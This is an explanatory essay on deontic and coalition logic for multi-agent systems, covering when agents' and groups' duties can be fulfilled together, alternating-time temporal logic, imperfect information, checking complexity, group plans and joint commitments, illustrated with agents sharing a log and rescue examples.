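The formula doesn't test whether each bearer can fulfil its duty without help. A designer who accepts the ability reading of "ought implies can" should therefore also check [C]φ for each duty φ with bearer C.

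### Bearers with no members in common

Coalition logic lets us prove the earlier claim that duties are jointly satisfiable if agents are independent, every bearer is effective for its own duty, and no agent belongs to two bearers. Let the bearers be C1, …, Ck and suppose [C1]φ1, …, [Ck]φk are all true.

1. C1 and C2 have no members in common, so superadditivity gives [C1 ∪ C2] (φ1 ∧ φ2).
2. C3 has no members in common with C1 ∪ C2, so we can apply superadditivity again to add φ3. Continuing in this way, we find that the union of all the bearers can ensure φ1 ∧ … ∧ φk.
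3. Some agents may have no duties. By the truth axiom, the coalition of these agents can ensure ⊤.
4. One more use of superadditivity gives [N] (φ1 ∧ … ∧ φk ∧ ⊤), which is equivalent to [N] (φ1 ∧ … ∧ φk).

If a bearer has several duties, we treat them as one duty to do everything they require, and the bearer must be effective for all of it at once.

Every use of superadditivity assumes independence, because the bearers' separate joint actions have to combine into one that is available. Suppose the log has a lock that lets only one agent write at a time, and a and b each have a duty to write. The bearers have no members in common, and each can guarantee that it writes by choosing to, but no available joint action has both writing. Identical copies of one program, which a later section covers, can also violate independence, because they may all make the same choice.

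The result implies that two separate coalitions can never be effective for contradictory outcomes, since together they could then ensure a contradiction. When one coalition consists of all the agents outside the other, this property is called regularity. Broersen, Mastop and colleagues (2008), in *A Deontic Logic for Socially Optimal Norms*, consider it central to the meaning of ability, because if a coalition can bring something about, the agents outside it cannot prevent it.

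Effectiveness is sufficient for joint satisfiability but not necessary, as the duty of a alone to get the log updated showed earlier.

### Bearers that share members

The argument fails when an agent belongs to more than one bearer, even if the agents are independent. Take a new rulebook for the same log, in which the pair {a, b} must update the log, a must wait, and b must wait. Perhaps one department wants fresh data and each programmer wants to save power. Every bearer is effective for its duty:

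| Bearer | Duty | Outcomes that fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | update the log | 10, 01 |
| {a} | wait | 01, 00 |
| {b} | wait | 10, 00 |

Any two of these duties can be satisfied together, but all three cannot. Superadditivity lets us combine the powers of a and b to get [{a, b}] (a waits ∧ b waits). We cannot then add the update, because {a, b} must also provide it and would have to take two different joint actions at once.

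The same problem arises when a single coalition has two duties. [C]φ and [C]ψ don't imply [C](φ ∧ ψ), because the joint action that ensures φ may differ from the one that ensures ψ. For example, agent a can write and can wait, but it can't do both. Ability therefore doesn't obey the agglomeration rule that standard deontic logic applies to obligation, so checking each duty separately is not enough to show that the coalition can fulfil them together.

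The positive result is still useful for large rulebooks in which some bearers overlap. We can sort the bearers into blocks, putting two bearers in the same block if they share a member or are connected by a chain of overlapping bearers. Different blocks have no members in common. If the agents in each block are effective for all the block's duties taken together, the argument above shows that the whole rulebook is satisfiable. For a hundred separate pairs of agents, we could then run a hundred small checks instead of one check on two hundred agents. If a block fails its check, the rulebook may still be satisfiable, because agents outside the block may be able to help. In the log, all three bearers fall into one block, so sorting them doesn't make the check any smaller.

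### What a coalition cannot do

Duties conflict when N is unable to ensure that all of them are fulfilled. Coalition logic expresses this as ¬[N] (φ1 ∧ … ∧ φk). Wang abbreviates such negations with an operator that means "coalition C is unable to ensure φ", and studies its laws. Wang proves that adding the operator produces no new theorems in the original language, so it can't detect a conflict that the test above misses.

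Some of the laws still make results easier to interpret. If N can't ensure φ, then φ is false in every possible next state, written [∅]¬φ. So when duties conflict, a breach is inevitable. If a coalition can't ensure an outcome, neither can any part of it, so if N can't fulfil all the duties together, no smaller coalition can guarantee that they are all fulfilled.

For coalitions between these extremes, Wang warns that a coalition's inability to ensure an outcome does not mean its opponents can prevent it. Agent a cannot ensure that the log is updated, but agent b cannot ensure that it is not. To prevent the update, b has to write if a writes and wait if a waits, so no single action by b works in both cases. A designer who learns that a cannot fulfil a duty alone should therefore not conclude that b can block it.

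Inabilities also don't combine the way abilities do. Neither a nor b alone can ensure an updated log, but together they can. For this reason I would treat inability as a weak safety guarantee. Wang gives the example of containment, where a mechanism is trustworthy because the AI system it contains is unable to circumvent it. In the log example, a cannot ensure that the log is corrupted, since b may wait. But a can still write, and if b also writes, the log is corrupted. To rule out a harm, a designer needs the stronger statement [∅] (no harm), or has to show that other agents can and will prevent it.

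### Duties over time

Many duties apply beyond the next step. An agent may have to finish a task eventually or keep something true indefinitely. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which extends the idea of coalition power to such cases.

ATL describes a system by a concurrent game structure, which connects many one-step games. It specifies a set of states, the basic facts that hold in each state, the actions available to each agent in each state, and the next state that each joint action leads to. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, define a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every state. Once the members of a coalition A have chosen strategies, the other agents' behaviour determines which of several possible paths through the states the system takes. A formula that begins with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩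 is true if A has strategies that give the required result on all those paths. There are three basic forms:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ ("next"): A can make φ true in the next state. This is the same as [A]φ.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φUψ ("until"): A can make ψ true eventually and keep φ true until then.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φRψ ("release"): A can keep ψ true up to and including the moment when φ becomes true, which releases A from the requirement. If φ never becomes true, ψ has to stay true forever.

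From these we can define ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ, "A can make φ true eventually", and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ, "A can keep φ true always".

The positive result for separate bearers also holds for strategies that run over time. If each of several separate coalitions has a strategy that fulfills its own duties from the same starting state, all the agents can follow these strategies at once. On every path that can then occur, each coalition follows its own strategy, so every duty is fulfilled.

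When two groups share a member, whether their duties can be jointly satisfied can depend on when the duties must be fulfilled. Suppose agent b can help either a or c in each round. Helping a refreshes the first log, which the pair {a, b} is responsible for, and helping c refreshes the second, which {b, c} is responsible for. Each pair can refresh its log in the next round, but b can't help both partners at once, so duties to refresh both logs in the next round conflict. Duties to refresh them in every round also conflict. If each pair only has to refresh its log eventually, b can help a and then c, which satisfies both duties.

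An eventual duty can also conflict with a duty of maintenance. In an example from Galimullin and colleagues, two robots carry an oxygen tank for Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The first robot can move left or right, the second can only move left, and the tank moves only if both go the same way. Moving left from the salon takes them to the balcony, and moving left again takes them to Bob's room. The balcony is warm, and the tank should stay out of the heat.

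Suppose the robots have a duty to get the tank to Bob eventually and a duty to keep it out of warm places until it reaches him. They can fulfil the first by moving left twice. They can fulfil the second, which has the form "at Bob R not warm", by pulling in opposite directions forever and never leaving the salon. But the only route to Bob leads over the balcony, so they can't fulfil both. We can test the two duties together with a single formula:

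⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩ (not warm) U (at Bob ∧ not warm)

It is false in the salon. Galimullin and colleagues then give the second robot the ability to move right, which opens a direct route. A later section covers such changes.

Some combinations of duties cannot be expressed in a single ATL formula. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* that ATL attaches each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ to a single temporal operator, and that the more expressive language ATL* removes this restriction. In ATL*, the general test is ⟨⟨N⟩⟩ (γ1 ∧ … ∧ γk), where each γ describes what one duty requires over time. ATL can express combined duties of maintenance, because always keeping φ true and always keeping ψ true amounts to always keeping φ ∧ ψ true.

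The combined test also depends on what agents can remember. Suppose b has to return to a depot after each refresh, and the depot state doesn't record which log b refreshed last. A strategy that assigns one action to each state will always send b from the depot to the same partner, so only one log gets refreshed. If b can remember what it has done, it can alternate. Strategies without memory are enough for a single "until" or "release" requirement when agents can see the current state, but testing only those strategies can make two jointly satisfiable duties look incompatible. A designer can avoid this by adding the missing information to the states.

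ATL can also express Hamblin's distinction between rulebooks that never lead to a quandary and those that merely allow agents to avoid one. Let V mark the states that agents enter by violating a norm, and suppose that the initial state is not one of them. The formula ⟨⟨N⟩⟩G¬V is true if the agents have a way of avoiding violations forever. The stronger property is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ V R (V ∨ ⟨⟨N⟩⟩X¬V)

This means the agents have a legal next step after any sequence of actions that contains no violation. The earlier rulebook for the log, with b offline in round 2, satisfies the first formula but not the second.

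### Agents that cannot see the whole state

So far we have assumed that agents know which state they are in. Suppose agent a must save a file to one of two disks, but only one disk works and a can't tell which. In either state, a can save the file by writing to the working disk, so [a] (saved) is true in both states, and a can even know that it is true. But a doesn't know which disk to write to.

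The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, in which an agent takes the same action in all states it can't tell apart. If agent a always writes to disk 1, it fails when disk 2 is the working one, and if it always writes to disk 2, it fails when disk 1 is. No uniform strategy succeeds in both states, so a lacks the ability that a duty to save the file seems to require. Jamroga and colleagues point out that a logic can describe which states agents can't distinguish and still let them act differently in those states, which effectively gives them perfect information.

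The same correction applies to the test for joint satisfiability. The formula [N] (saved) is true in each state, even though a system whose agents all lack the information can't reliably comply. For such a system, the designer should look for one joint strategy that each agent can follow based on what it observes, and that fulfils the duties in every state the agents can't rule out.

The result about separate bearers still holds if each bearer has uniform strategies that work in all of those states. When we combine the strategies, each agent keeps its own and needs no new information. Whether a group can fulfil its duty, however, depends on what its members can tell each other. When another agent b knows which disk works but can't write, the pair {a, b} can save the file if b can pass this information to a in time. Otherwise the pair can do no more than a alone, even though its members together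 know everything necessary.

### Model checking and satisfiability

In model checking, a designer has a description of the system and checks whether a formula is true in it. In the satisfiability problem, the designer has only a formula and tries to determine whether any system could make it true.

Model checking can test whether agents can fulfil all their duties together. For a single step, a program can check each joint action for an outcome that fulfils every duty. To check [C]φ for a smaller coalition, it groups the joint actions by what C does and looks for a group in which every outcome satisfies φ. For ATL, Galimullin and colleagues report that model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model and the formula. However, the model includes a table of outcomes that grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 30 agents that can each write or wait, the table has more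 than a billion entries for every state. The polynomial bound also doesn't apply to ATL* formulas that combine several temporal duties.

Imperfect information makes the problem harder. Galimullin and colleagues report that model checking is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for ATEL, which adds knowledge to ATL. A program can solve problems in this class in polynomial time if it can get instant answers to NP problems, such as whether a suitable uniform strategy exists. The usual method of finding the best action separately for each state no longer works, because an agent must choose the same action in all states it can't tell apart.

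Pauly showed that satisfiability for coalition logic is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. He attributes this to coalitions' ability to combine their strategies, without which the problem would be NP-complete.

A satisfiability check by itself is a poor test of a rulebook. The formula [N] (φ1 ∧ … ∧ φk) is satisfiable whenever the duties' contents are logically consistent, because we can always invent a system in which some joint action fulfils them. This is the lenient standard of von Wright and Barcan Marcus, and the original log duties meet it.

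The check becomes informative when we add what we know about the system. If we add that two writes inevitably corrupt the log, the combined formula is no longer satisfiable. A designer can also use the check before a system exists, by listing the powers each agent should have, the facts no design can change and the duties the rulebook will impose, and then checking whether any system could satisfy them all. For example, no system can let agent a guarantee that the log is updated and also let agent b guarantee that it is not, so a specification that demands both powers has to change.

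## Conflicts between the duties of groups and of their members

Earlier sections covered whether everyone can comply with the duties in a given rulebook. Some deontic logicians instead derive what each agent and each group ought to do from a ranking of outcomes. If all the duties come from one ranking, a group's duties never conflict with those of its own members, but the duties of two partly overlapping groups can conflict. With several rankings, even a single agent can face a conflict.

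### Duties derived from the best choices

John Horty developed this approach for STIT logic in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, use it to build a theory of group duties. In their models each agent has a finite list of actions, agents are independent, and a moral code marks every joint action as ideal (1) or not ideal (0). Following Horty, they compare a group's actions by dominance:

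- An action x of group G weakly dominates an action y of G if x leads to a result at least as good as y does, whatever the agents outside G do.
- It strongly dominates y if, in addition, y does not weakly dominate x.
- An action is optimal for G if no other action of G strongly dominates it.

Group G ought to see to it that φ (written O_G φ) if every optimal action of G ensures φ whatever the other agents do. A single agent counts as a group with one member.

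We can try this on the shared log, with a code on which only an updated log is ideal:

| | b writes | b waits |
|---|---|---|
| **a writes** | corrupted, 0 | updated, 1 |
| **a waits** | updated, 1 | stale, 0 |

For agent a, writing is better if b waits, and waiting is better if b writes. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and a has no duty to do either. The same is true of b. No agent is outside the pair {a, b}, so the pair's optimal actions are the two joint actions with value 1. The pair therefore ought to update the log, although neither member has a duty to write or to wait.

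Now suppose the code assigns 0 only to a corrupted log, so a stale log also gets a 1. If a waits, the value is 1 whatever b does, but if a writes, the value is 0 when b also writes. Waiting strongly dominates writing, so a ought to wait, and the same holds for b. The pair has three optimal actions, and a writes in one of them. The pair therefore ought to keep the log uncorrupted but has no duty to see to it that a waits. Tamminga and Hindriks use two tables with this structure, both adapted from Horty, to prove that a group's duties do not imply its members' duties, or vice versa.

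The logic also distinguishes two inferences that the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith took to have the same form. In the first, "and" joins two things that one agent ought to bring about: if agent i ought to bring about both φ and ψ, then i ought to bring about φ and i ought to bring about ψ. In the second, "and" joins two agents who share an obligation: if i and j together ought to bring about φ, then i ought to bring about φ and j ought to bring about φ. Lawford-Smith rejected the second, which is much less plausible, and so doubted the first. Tamminga and Hindriks prove that the first is valid and the second is not.

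Duties derived in this way have two properties that stipulated duties often lack. If O_G φ is true, G is able to see to it that φ, because a group with finitely many actions always has at least one optimal action, and that action ensures φ. Derived duties therefore satisfy the ability reading of "ought implies can". And each bearer's duties agglomerate, so a bearer that acts optimally fulfils all its duties at once. (With infinitely many actions there may be no optimal one, since each may have a better one above it. Tamminga and Hindriks then require that for every action that leaves φ open there is a better one that ensures φ, and that everything at least as good as that one ensures φ too.)

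### Duties in the interest of a group

The same outcome may be good for one group and bad for another. Kooi and Tamminga (2006), in *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic*, extended Horty's logic to sentences of the form "group G ought to see to it that φ in the interest of group F". G acts, and outcomes are ranked by F's interest. The two groups may be identical, overlap, or share no members. A later paper, *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008), uses this language to determine when conflicts can arise.

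Both papers apply the logic to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Broersen and colleagues give a convenient version in which two players, Row and Column, each either tell the other the truth or lie. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column tells the truth | Column lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Row tells the truth** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row lies** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If we take the pair's interest to be the average of the two payoffs, dominance yields these duties:

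| Who acts | In Row's interest | In Column's interest | In the pair's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | lie | tell the truth | tell the truth |
| Column | tell the truth | lie | tell the truth |
| The pair | Row lies, Column tells the truth | Row tells the truth, Column lies | both tell the truth |

Row, for example, ought to lie in its own interest, because lying gives it 4 points instead of 3 if Column is truthful and 1 instead of 0 if Column lies. But Row ought to tell the truth in the pair's interest, because this raises the pair's average by one point whatever Column does.

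The duties within any one column of this table can be fulfilled together, and all the conflicts are between columns. Row's duty conflicts with the pair's when Row's duty comes from Row's interest and the pair's duty comes from the pair's interest. So on this analysis, the dilemma doesn't show that individual and group duties are incompatible as such.

The result for the pair depends on the payoffs. If a lone liar received 8 instead of 4, each player would still do better by lying, but the average payoff would be highest when exactly one of them lies. The pair would then have a duty to ensure that exactly one of them lies, and neither player would have a duty, in the pair's interest, to be the honest one.

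### When a conflict is possible

The duties of two groups conflict when the groups cannot both fulfil them. A group that ought to see to it that φ also ought to see to whatever φ makes inevitable, so we can always restate such a conflict as one group having a duty to bring about φ and the other a duty to bring about ¬φ.

One group with one code never faces a conflict. A review of *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* explains that this follows from agglomeration and "ought implies can". If a group had a duty to bring about φ and a duty to bring about ¬φ, agglomeration would give it a duty to bring about a contradiction, which "ought implies can" rules out because nobody can do that. For the remaining cases, with two groups, two codes or both, the paper proves necessary and sufficient conditions. The table below reconstructs such conditions from the definition of dominance and does not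 use the paper's wording. It assumes that every group has at least one member and that a group's interest is the average of its members' interests. "Possible" means that a conflict arises in at least one situation.

| Groups that act | Interests | A conflict is possible exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| one group | two | the interests are those of different groups |
| two groups | one | the acting groups share a member and neither contains the other |
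| two groups | two different ones | the acting groups share a member |

When the two interest groups differ, some agent m belongs to only one of them, and we can use m to construct a conflict. Let an agent who belongs to every acting group choose between x and y, and let nobody else's actions matter. Suppose that m gets n more points under x than under y, where n is the number of agents, and that everyone else gets one point fewer. Then x raises the average in the interest group that contains m and lowers it in the other, so one interest requires x and the other requires y.

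Conflicts are harder to construct under a single code. The duties of groups with no members in common cannot conflict, because each group can ensure that its own duty is fulfilled, so the earlier result about separate bearers applies.

The duties of a group and of a larger group that contains it cannot conflict either. If F is part of G, it cannot be that F ought to bring about φ while G ought to bring about ¬φ. Tamminga and Hindriks prove this with a lemma from the 2008 paper. The idea is to improve part of a group's action without making the whole action worse.

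1. Take any optimal action of G. It ensures ¬φ, so the part that F's members play in it cannot be optimal for F.
2. F therefore has an optimal action that strongly dominates this part. Let F's members switch to it while the rest of G carries on as before.
3. By the lemma, G's new action is at least as good as the old one, whatever the agents outside G do. So it is still optimal for G and still ensures ¬φ.
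4. But the new action contains an optimal action of F, so it also ensures φ, which is a contradiction.

That leaves groups that share some members but each also have a member of their own. Tamminga and Hindriks illustrate this with a rescue at sea, using a pattern of values from the 2008 paper. Angela and Bob can save a drowning person if both swim out. Charlotte can't swim well, but she can operate a dinghy. She and Bob can also save the person if he goes with her, but he can't do both.

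If Angela and Bob swim out together, the rescue succeeds whatever Charlotte does. Each of their other joint actions fails if Charlotte stays on the beach, so swimming out together is their only optimal action. By the same reasoning, the only optimal action for Bob and Charlotte is to take the dinghy. Angela and Bob therefore have a duty that requires Bob to swim, while Bob and Charlotte have a duty that requires him not to. As a group, the three have no duty either way, since both rescues are equally good.

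This conflict need not put the person at risk. If Bob and Charlotte take the dinghy, Angela and Bob breach their duty as a pair, but the person is safe, which is the code's only goal. The duties clash because each pair plans for the worst the third agent might do. A designer who controls all three agents can choose either rescue and ignore the breach. If Charlotte may be offline, however, Angela and Bob's duty is worth keeping as a fallback.

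The table covers only two acting groups at a time, and earlier examples showed that pairwise checks can miss conflicts. But the switching argument can be extended beyond the theorems that Tamminga and Hindriks state, to cover whole rulebooks. If all duties come from one ranking, and any two bearers either share no members or one contains the other, then all the duties can be fulfilled together. To show this, we start with an optimal action for each of the largest bearers and work inwards. Wherever a smaller bearer's part is not optimal, we replace it with an optimal action that dominates it. Each replacement keeps the actions of the surrounding groups optimal and doesn't change the actions of groups that share no members with the smaller bearer. At the end, every bearer is acting optimally and so fulfils its duties.

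This explains the conflict in the original log rulebook, under which a must write, b must write, and the pair must keep the log uncorrupted. The bearers {a}, {b} and {a, b} meet the condition, but the duties are not jointly satisfiable, so no single ranking of the outcomes could have produced all three. The duties to write must have been assigned for one purpose and the duty to protect the log for another. A designer who finds such a conflict should look for the two purposes before rewording the rules.

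### Putting society's interest first

The conflict conditions show where conflicts can occur but not which duty should take priority. Broersen and colleagues give priority to all the agents taken together. They add the agents' preferences to coalition logic, whose axioms the previous section set out, and forbid choices that ignore the interest of society as a whole. They offer the resulting obligations as suggestions to a legislator deciding which norms to introduce, and don't claim that this is what "ought" means.

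Their standard is Pareto efficiency. A result is efficient if no available alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A coalition's choice is a violation if the other agents could respond in a way that makes the result inefficient. The coalition is permitted to choose φ if some choice that isn't a violation ensures φ. It is forbidden to choose φ if every choice that ensures φ is a violation, and obliged to choose φ if every choice that isn't a violation ensures φ.

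In the lying game, both players would prefer mutual honesty to mutual lying, so the outcome in which both lie is inefficient. Because Column may lie too, Row's lie is a violation, and the logic forbids it. More generally, the logic forbids a coalition to choose φ if choosing φ is rational for the coalition but choosing ¬φ is rational for all the agents together. Kooi and Tamminga would represent the same situation as two duties under two codes and leave the conflict unresolved.

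Pareto efficiency is a weak standard for this purpose. Broersen and colleagues introduce the game with a legislator who treats every outcome with a lie as a violation, but their formal definition is more lenient. If only Row lies, the outcome is efficient, because any other outcome would leave Row worse off. A legislator who wants both players to be honest needs a stronger standard, such as the average payoff.

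The requirement that a choice be safe against every response can also give an agent contradictory obligations. In the example of the door that opens only if two guards turn their keys together, suppose both guards want it open. If one guard turns her key, the door may still stay shut, because the other may not turn hers. If she doesn't turn it, the door certainly stays shut. So every choice she has is a violation. Since she has no choices that aren't violations, it is trivially true that all such choices ensure φ, whatever φ is. She is therefore obliged both to turn the key and not to turn it.

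Broersen and colleagues accept that a coalition can have contradictory obligations when it is powerless or when the optimum is out of reach, and that in their logic "ought" does not imply "can". For the single guard, the result resembles deontic explosion. Horty's definition handles her case better. It implies that she ought to turn the key, because turning it is never worse than leaving it and is sometimes better. Both approaches sensibly imply that the two guards together ought to open the door.

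Broersen and colleagues also define obligations that serve the interest of a chosen coalition instead of everyone's, and relate them to Kooi and Tamminga's work. If a coalition acts in its own interest, its obligations reduce to what is rational for it.

### From a group's duty to its members' duties

When a pair of agents ought to update a log but neither agent has a duty of its own, it isn't obvious what either should do. Collectivist philosophers hold that a group's duty is something more than its members' duties, and individualists deny this.

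Tamminga and Hindriks defend collectivism, though they assume that a group is just a set of individuals and that a group action is just a combination of individual actions. They deny only that statements about a group's duties are equivalent to combinations of statements about its members' individual duties. In the example of the log with the update code, a and b each perform an individually optimal action in all four cells of the table, but the pair acts optimally in only two. Even a complete record of whether each agent did its individual best is therefore not enough to determine whether the pair did what it ought to do.

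According to Tamminga and Hindriks, when a group has a duty, each member has a duty to help the group fulfil it. They call this a member obligation and define it using a group plan, a non-empty set of the group's optimal actions that the members have adopted. A member fulfils this obligation if it does its part of one of the joint actions in the plan.

Suppose a and b adopt a plan containing both of the best joint actions (either a writes and b waits, or a waits and b writes). If both agents write, each fulfills its member obligation by doing its part of one of these joint actions, but the log is corrupted. Tamminga and Hindriks call such a plan irrational because it leaves the coordination problem unsolved. In their example, Angela and Bob can save a swimmer if they both swim or both take a boat, and they agree to do "one or the other".

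Tamminga and Duijf (2017), in *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, study groups whose members design a plan and then publicly adopt it, and characterise the conditions under which a plan successfully coordinates them. Tamminga and Hindriks state a condition of this kind, called closedness, which they trace to John Nash's work on games. A plan is closed if replacing one member's part in any of its joint actions with that member's part in another of its joint actions always gives a joint action that is also in the plan.

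| What the plan allows | Closed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| a writes and b waits | yes | there is nothing to mix |
| a writes and b waits, or a waits and b writes | no | both may write, or both may wait |
| a writes or waits, and b waits | yes | b waits in either case |
| anything except both writing | no | both may write |

The last two plans are available only under the code that just rules out corruption, because a stale log is not optimal under the update code.

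A closed plan gives each member its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of choices from these lists is in the plan. As with Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws for robots, each agent can follow its own restriction without knowing which allowed action the others have picked. If everyone complies, the group fulfils its duty. Closedness is slightly stronger than this guarantee requires. If all four outcomes were equally good, a plan allowing only "both write" and "both wait" would not be closed, but the group would fulfil its duty whichever of the two actions each member chose.

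Publicly adopting a plan changes what the agents can expect of each other. Before there is a plan, agent a has no reason to prefer writing to waiting. Once the agents have agreed that a writes and b waits, and each knows that the other knows this, a can count on b to wait, so writing is a's only good option.

Closed plans also help to explain failures. If every member follows a closed plan, the group fulfils its duty, so a failure means that at least one member departed from the plan. If the plan is not closed, the group may fail even though everyone complied, in which case the fault lies in the plan. Success does not show that members complied, because a group may succeed even though every member disobeyed. For example, if the plan is for a to write to the log and b to wait, but a waits and b writes, the log is still updated.

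### When a member's duties pull apart

A plan can create a new conflict, even under a single code. For example, under the code in which only corruption counts as bad, *a* individually ought to wait. But the pair may adopt the plan in which *a* writes and *b* waits, since this is one of its optimal joint actions. As a member of the pair, *a* then ought to write.

Tamminga and Hindriks describe a similar case in which Angela can save the drowning person by swimming and Bob can by taking the boat. As an individual, Angela ought to swim. But if they agree that Bob will go alone, her member obligation is to stay on the beach. Fulfilling an individual duty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fulfilling a member obligation, and Tamminga and Hindriks allow that the reasons for either may outweigh those for the other.

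A designer can always avoid this kind of conflict if there is only one code. By the switching argument, some optimal group action consists entirely of actions that are optimal for the individual members. If the plan contains only this joint action, no agent has a member obligation that conflicts with an individual duty. In the log example, both wait, and in the example of Angela and Bob, both go to the rescue. These plans involve some waste, since the log goes stale and two people do the work of one, but if that waste matters, the code should have accounted for it.

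Any choice of plan may fail to help if the member has reasons that the group does not share. Dietz (2021) argues that people sometimes ought not to do their part in what their group ought to do, because they have special reasons of their own not to. For example, when b is offline and only a can write, agent a might have promised its owner to save power. In Kooi and Tamminga's terms, this case has two interests and two acting groups that share a member, which is enough to make a conflict possible. Dietz expects such ethical conflicts to also produce conflicts about what it is rational to do.

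### The individualist reply

Individualists can point out that member obligations belong to individuals. Once the pair has a plan, its duty consists of "a writes" and "b waits", and no one else has to do anything. On this view, the group's duty was shorthand for two individual duties that the agents had not yet worked out.

Tamminga and Hindriks answer that a member obligation refers essentially to the group. Members can work out what each of them ought to do only by first asking what the group ought to do. They also note that the equivalence fails in one direction, since the group can fulfil its duty even if no members fulfil their own.

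The individualist has a point about running the system, since a designer can choose the plan, give *a* the instruction "write", and never mention the pair to either program. The group's duty becomes important again when something goes wrong. If *b* writes by mistake and *a* notices in time, *a* should wait, because following its instruction would corrupt the log. The only reason for *a* to depart from that instruction is the pair's duty to get the log updated.

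An individualist might build this flexibility into the individual duties by making them conditional, so that a ought to write if b waits and wait if b writes, and likewise for b. This works for the log because the agents fulfil all the conditional duties exactly when one writes and the other waits, which is exactly when the pair fulfils its duty.

A group can fail in its duty even when every member fulfills their own. Suppose two agents exchange data in either an old or a new format. The result is worth 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if the formats differ. Each agent ought to use whatever format the other uses. If both use the old format, they have fulfilled these conditional duties, and neither has an unconditional duty to switch, because the new format is worse if the other agent keeps using the old one. Yet the pair ought to use the new format. In game theory,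 both outcomes with matching formats are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can improve the result by changing its own action alone, and the pair is in the worse of the two.

The individualist could add a duty for each agent to propose a switch. But to know what to propose, an agent has to compare the joint actions available to the pair, and Tamminga and Hindriks say this kind of reasoning cannot be left out. I find their case convincing on this point, but it concerns where the members' duties come from and is not a reason to build a separate program to represent the group.

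### Agents that have not committed themselves

A group plan rests on the assumption that every member has agreed to take part, but an agent may refuse or not answer. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, propose a logic that distinguishes these cases. Its models are simplicial complexes, structures built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Each point represents one agent's commitments, and an edge or triangle connects agents who have committed to one another.

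In their main example, Alex uses a group chat to invite Baldo and Carla to a party, and Baldo accepts. If Carla declines, the model is a triangle, and all three are jointly committed to Alex and Baldo coming and Carla staying away. If Carla never replies, the model has only an edge between Alex and Baldo. "Carla comes" is false in both cases, but Carla is committed to staying away only in the triangle. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana count a refusal as a commitment because others may rely on it. If Carla turns up after declining, she can't expect there to be room for her.

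In the logic, D_G φ means that the members of G are jointly committed to φ. It is true in a configuration X if every member of G is present in X and φ holds in all configurations that contain the same points for G's members. A group that is not fully present therefore has no joint commitments, so a small group's commitment does not necessarily carry over to a larger group that includes it. In coalition logic, by contrast, adding members to a coalition never removes its power to bring something about.

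Pairwise commitments don't create a group commitment either. If Alex, Baldo and Carla each agree with the other two, in separate private conversations, to come, then each pair is jointly committed but the group of three is not. The model represents this as three edges with no triangle in the middle. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana compare this to banks that reach agreements in pairs without settling on a common strategy.

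When a group's success depends on what outsiders do, it matters whether an outsider has refused to act or has merely not replied. Suppose agents a and b plan to update the log, and a third agent, c, could also write to it. If c has promised to wait, a and b can rely on the slot being free. If c has not replied, "c writes" is still false in the model, but only because c is absent from it, so a designer who wants assurance should check whether c is committed to waiting.

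The logic is less suitable for detecting conflicts between duties. Under one of its axioms, if a group is jointly committed to φ, then φ is true. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana justify this by assuming that agents are faithful to their commitments, and they leave unfaithful agents to future work. However, the axiom also prevents two groups from being committed to φ and to ¬φ in the same configuration, since both would have to be true. If we expressed the three original log duties as commitments, they could not all hold in any configuration. The conflict would appear only as the absence of such a configuration, and the model would not show which group had committed to what.

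Commitments can change, however. The dynamic version of the logic adds operators for what is true after a group chooses among mutually exclusive commitments, and it updates the model by keeping only the configurations compatible with that choice. If Baldo first answers that he will let the others know, the model contains one configuration in which he comes and one in which he doesn't, and his later decision removes one of them. Both before and after he decides, Alex and Carla, who have both said yes, are jointly committed to coming.

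## Algorithms that check norms, and what they cost

A program that checks norms takes a description of the system, a set of norms and usually an aim the norms should achieve. It may only have to judge existing norms, or it may have to find norms that work. Finding them is usually harder, because the number of possible sets of norms grows exponentially with the number of things that norms could forbid.

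Computer scientists compare such tasks by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input. A task is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, which is usually considered practical. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a program can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in co-NP if it can verify a proposed counterexample in polynomial time. The hardest problems in these classes are called NP-complete and co-NP-complete, and every known algorithm for them takes more than polynomial time on some inputs.

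### Useful social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz model one agent at a time, with a finite set of states and a set of actions. A social law forbids agents from taking certain actions in certain states. The model represents the other agents' behaviour as uncertainty about the results of an action. For example, a car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or collide, but under suitable traffic rules it will complete it. A stricter law may remove possible results of an action that stays legal, but it never adds any.

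The designer then marks as focal the states that an agent may start from or need to reach. A legal plan assigns a legal action to every state. A law is useful if, for every pair of focal states, some legal plan is certain to take the agent from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

Each prohibition helps an agent predict the others but also removes one of its own options. The robots can block one another if there are too few prohibitions, and they cannot reach their goals if there are too many. If a law forbids every action in some state, no legal plan exists, so a useful law never puts an agent in one of Hamblin's quandaries.

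A useful law also makes the agents' goals jointly satisfiable. Each agent has a plan that achieves its goal whatever the others lawfully do, so all of them can carry out their plans at once. The designer can establish this without a table of joint actions, but needs a correct account of what each action can lead to under the law.

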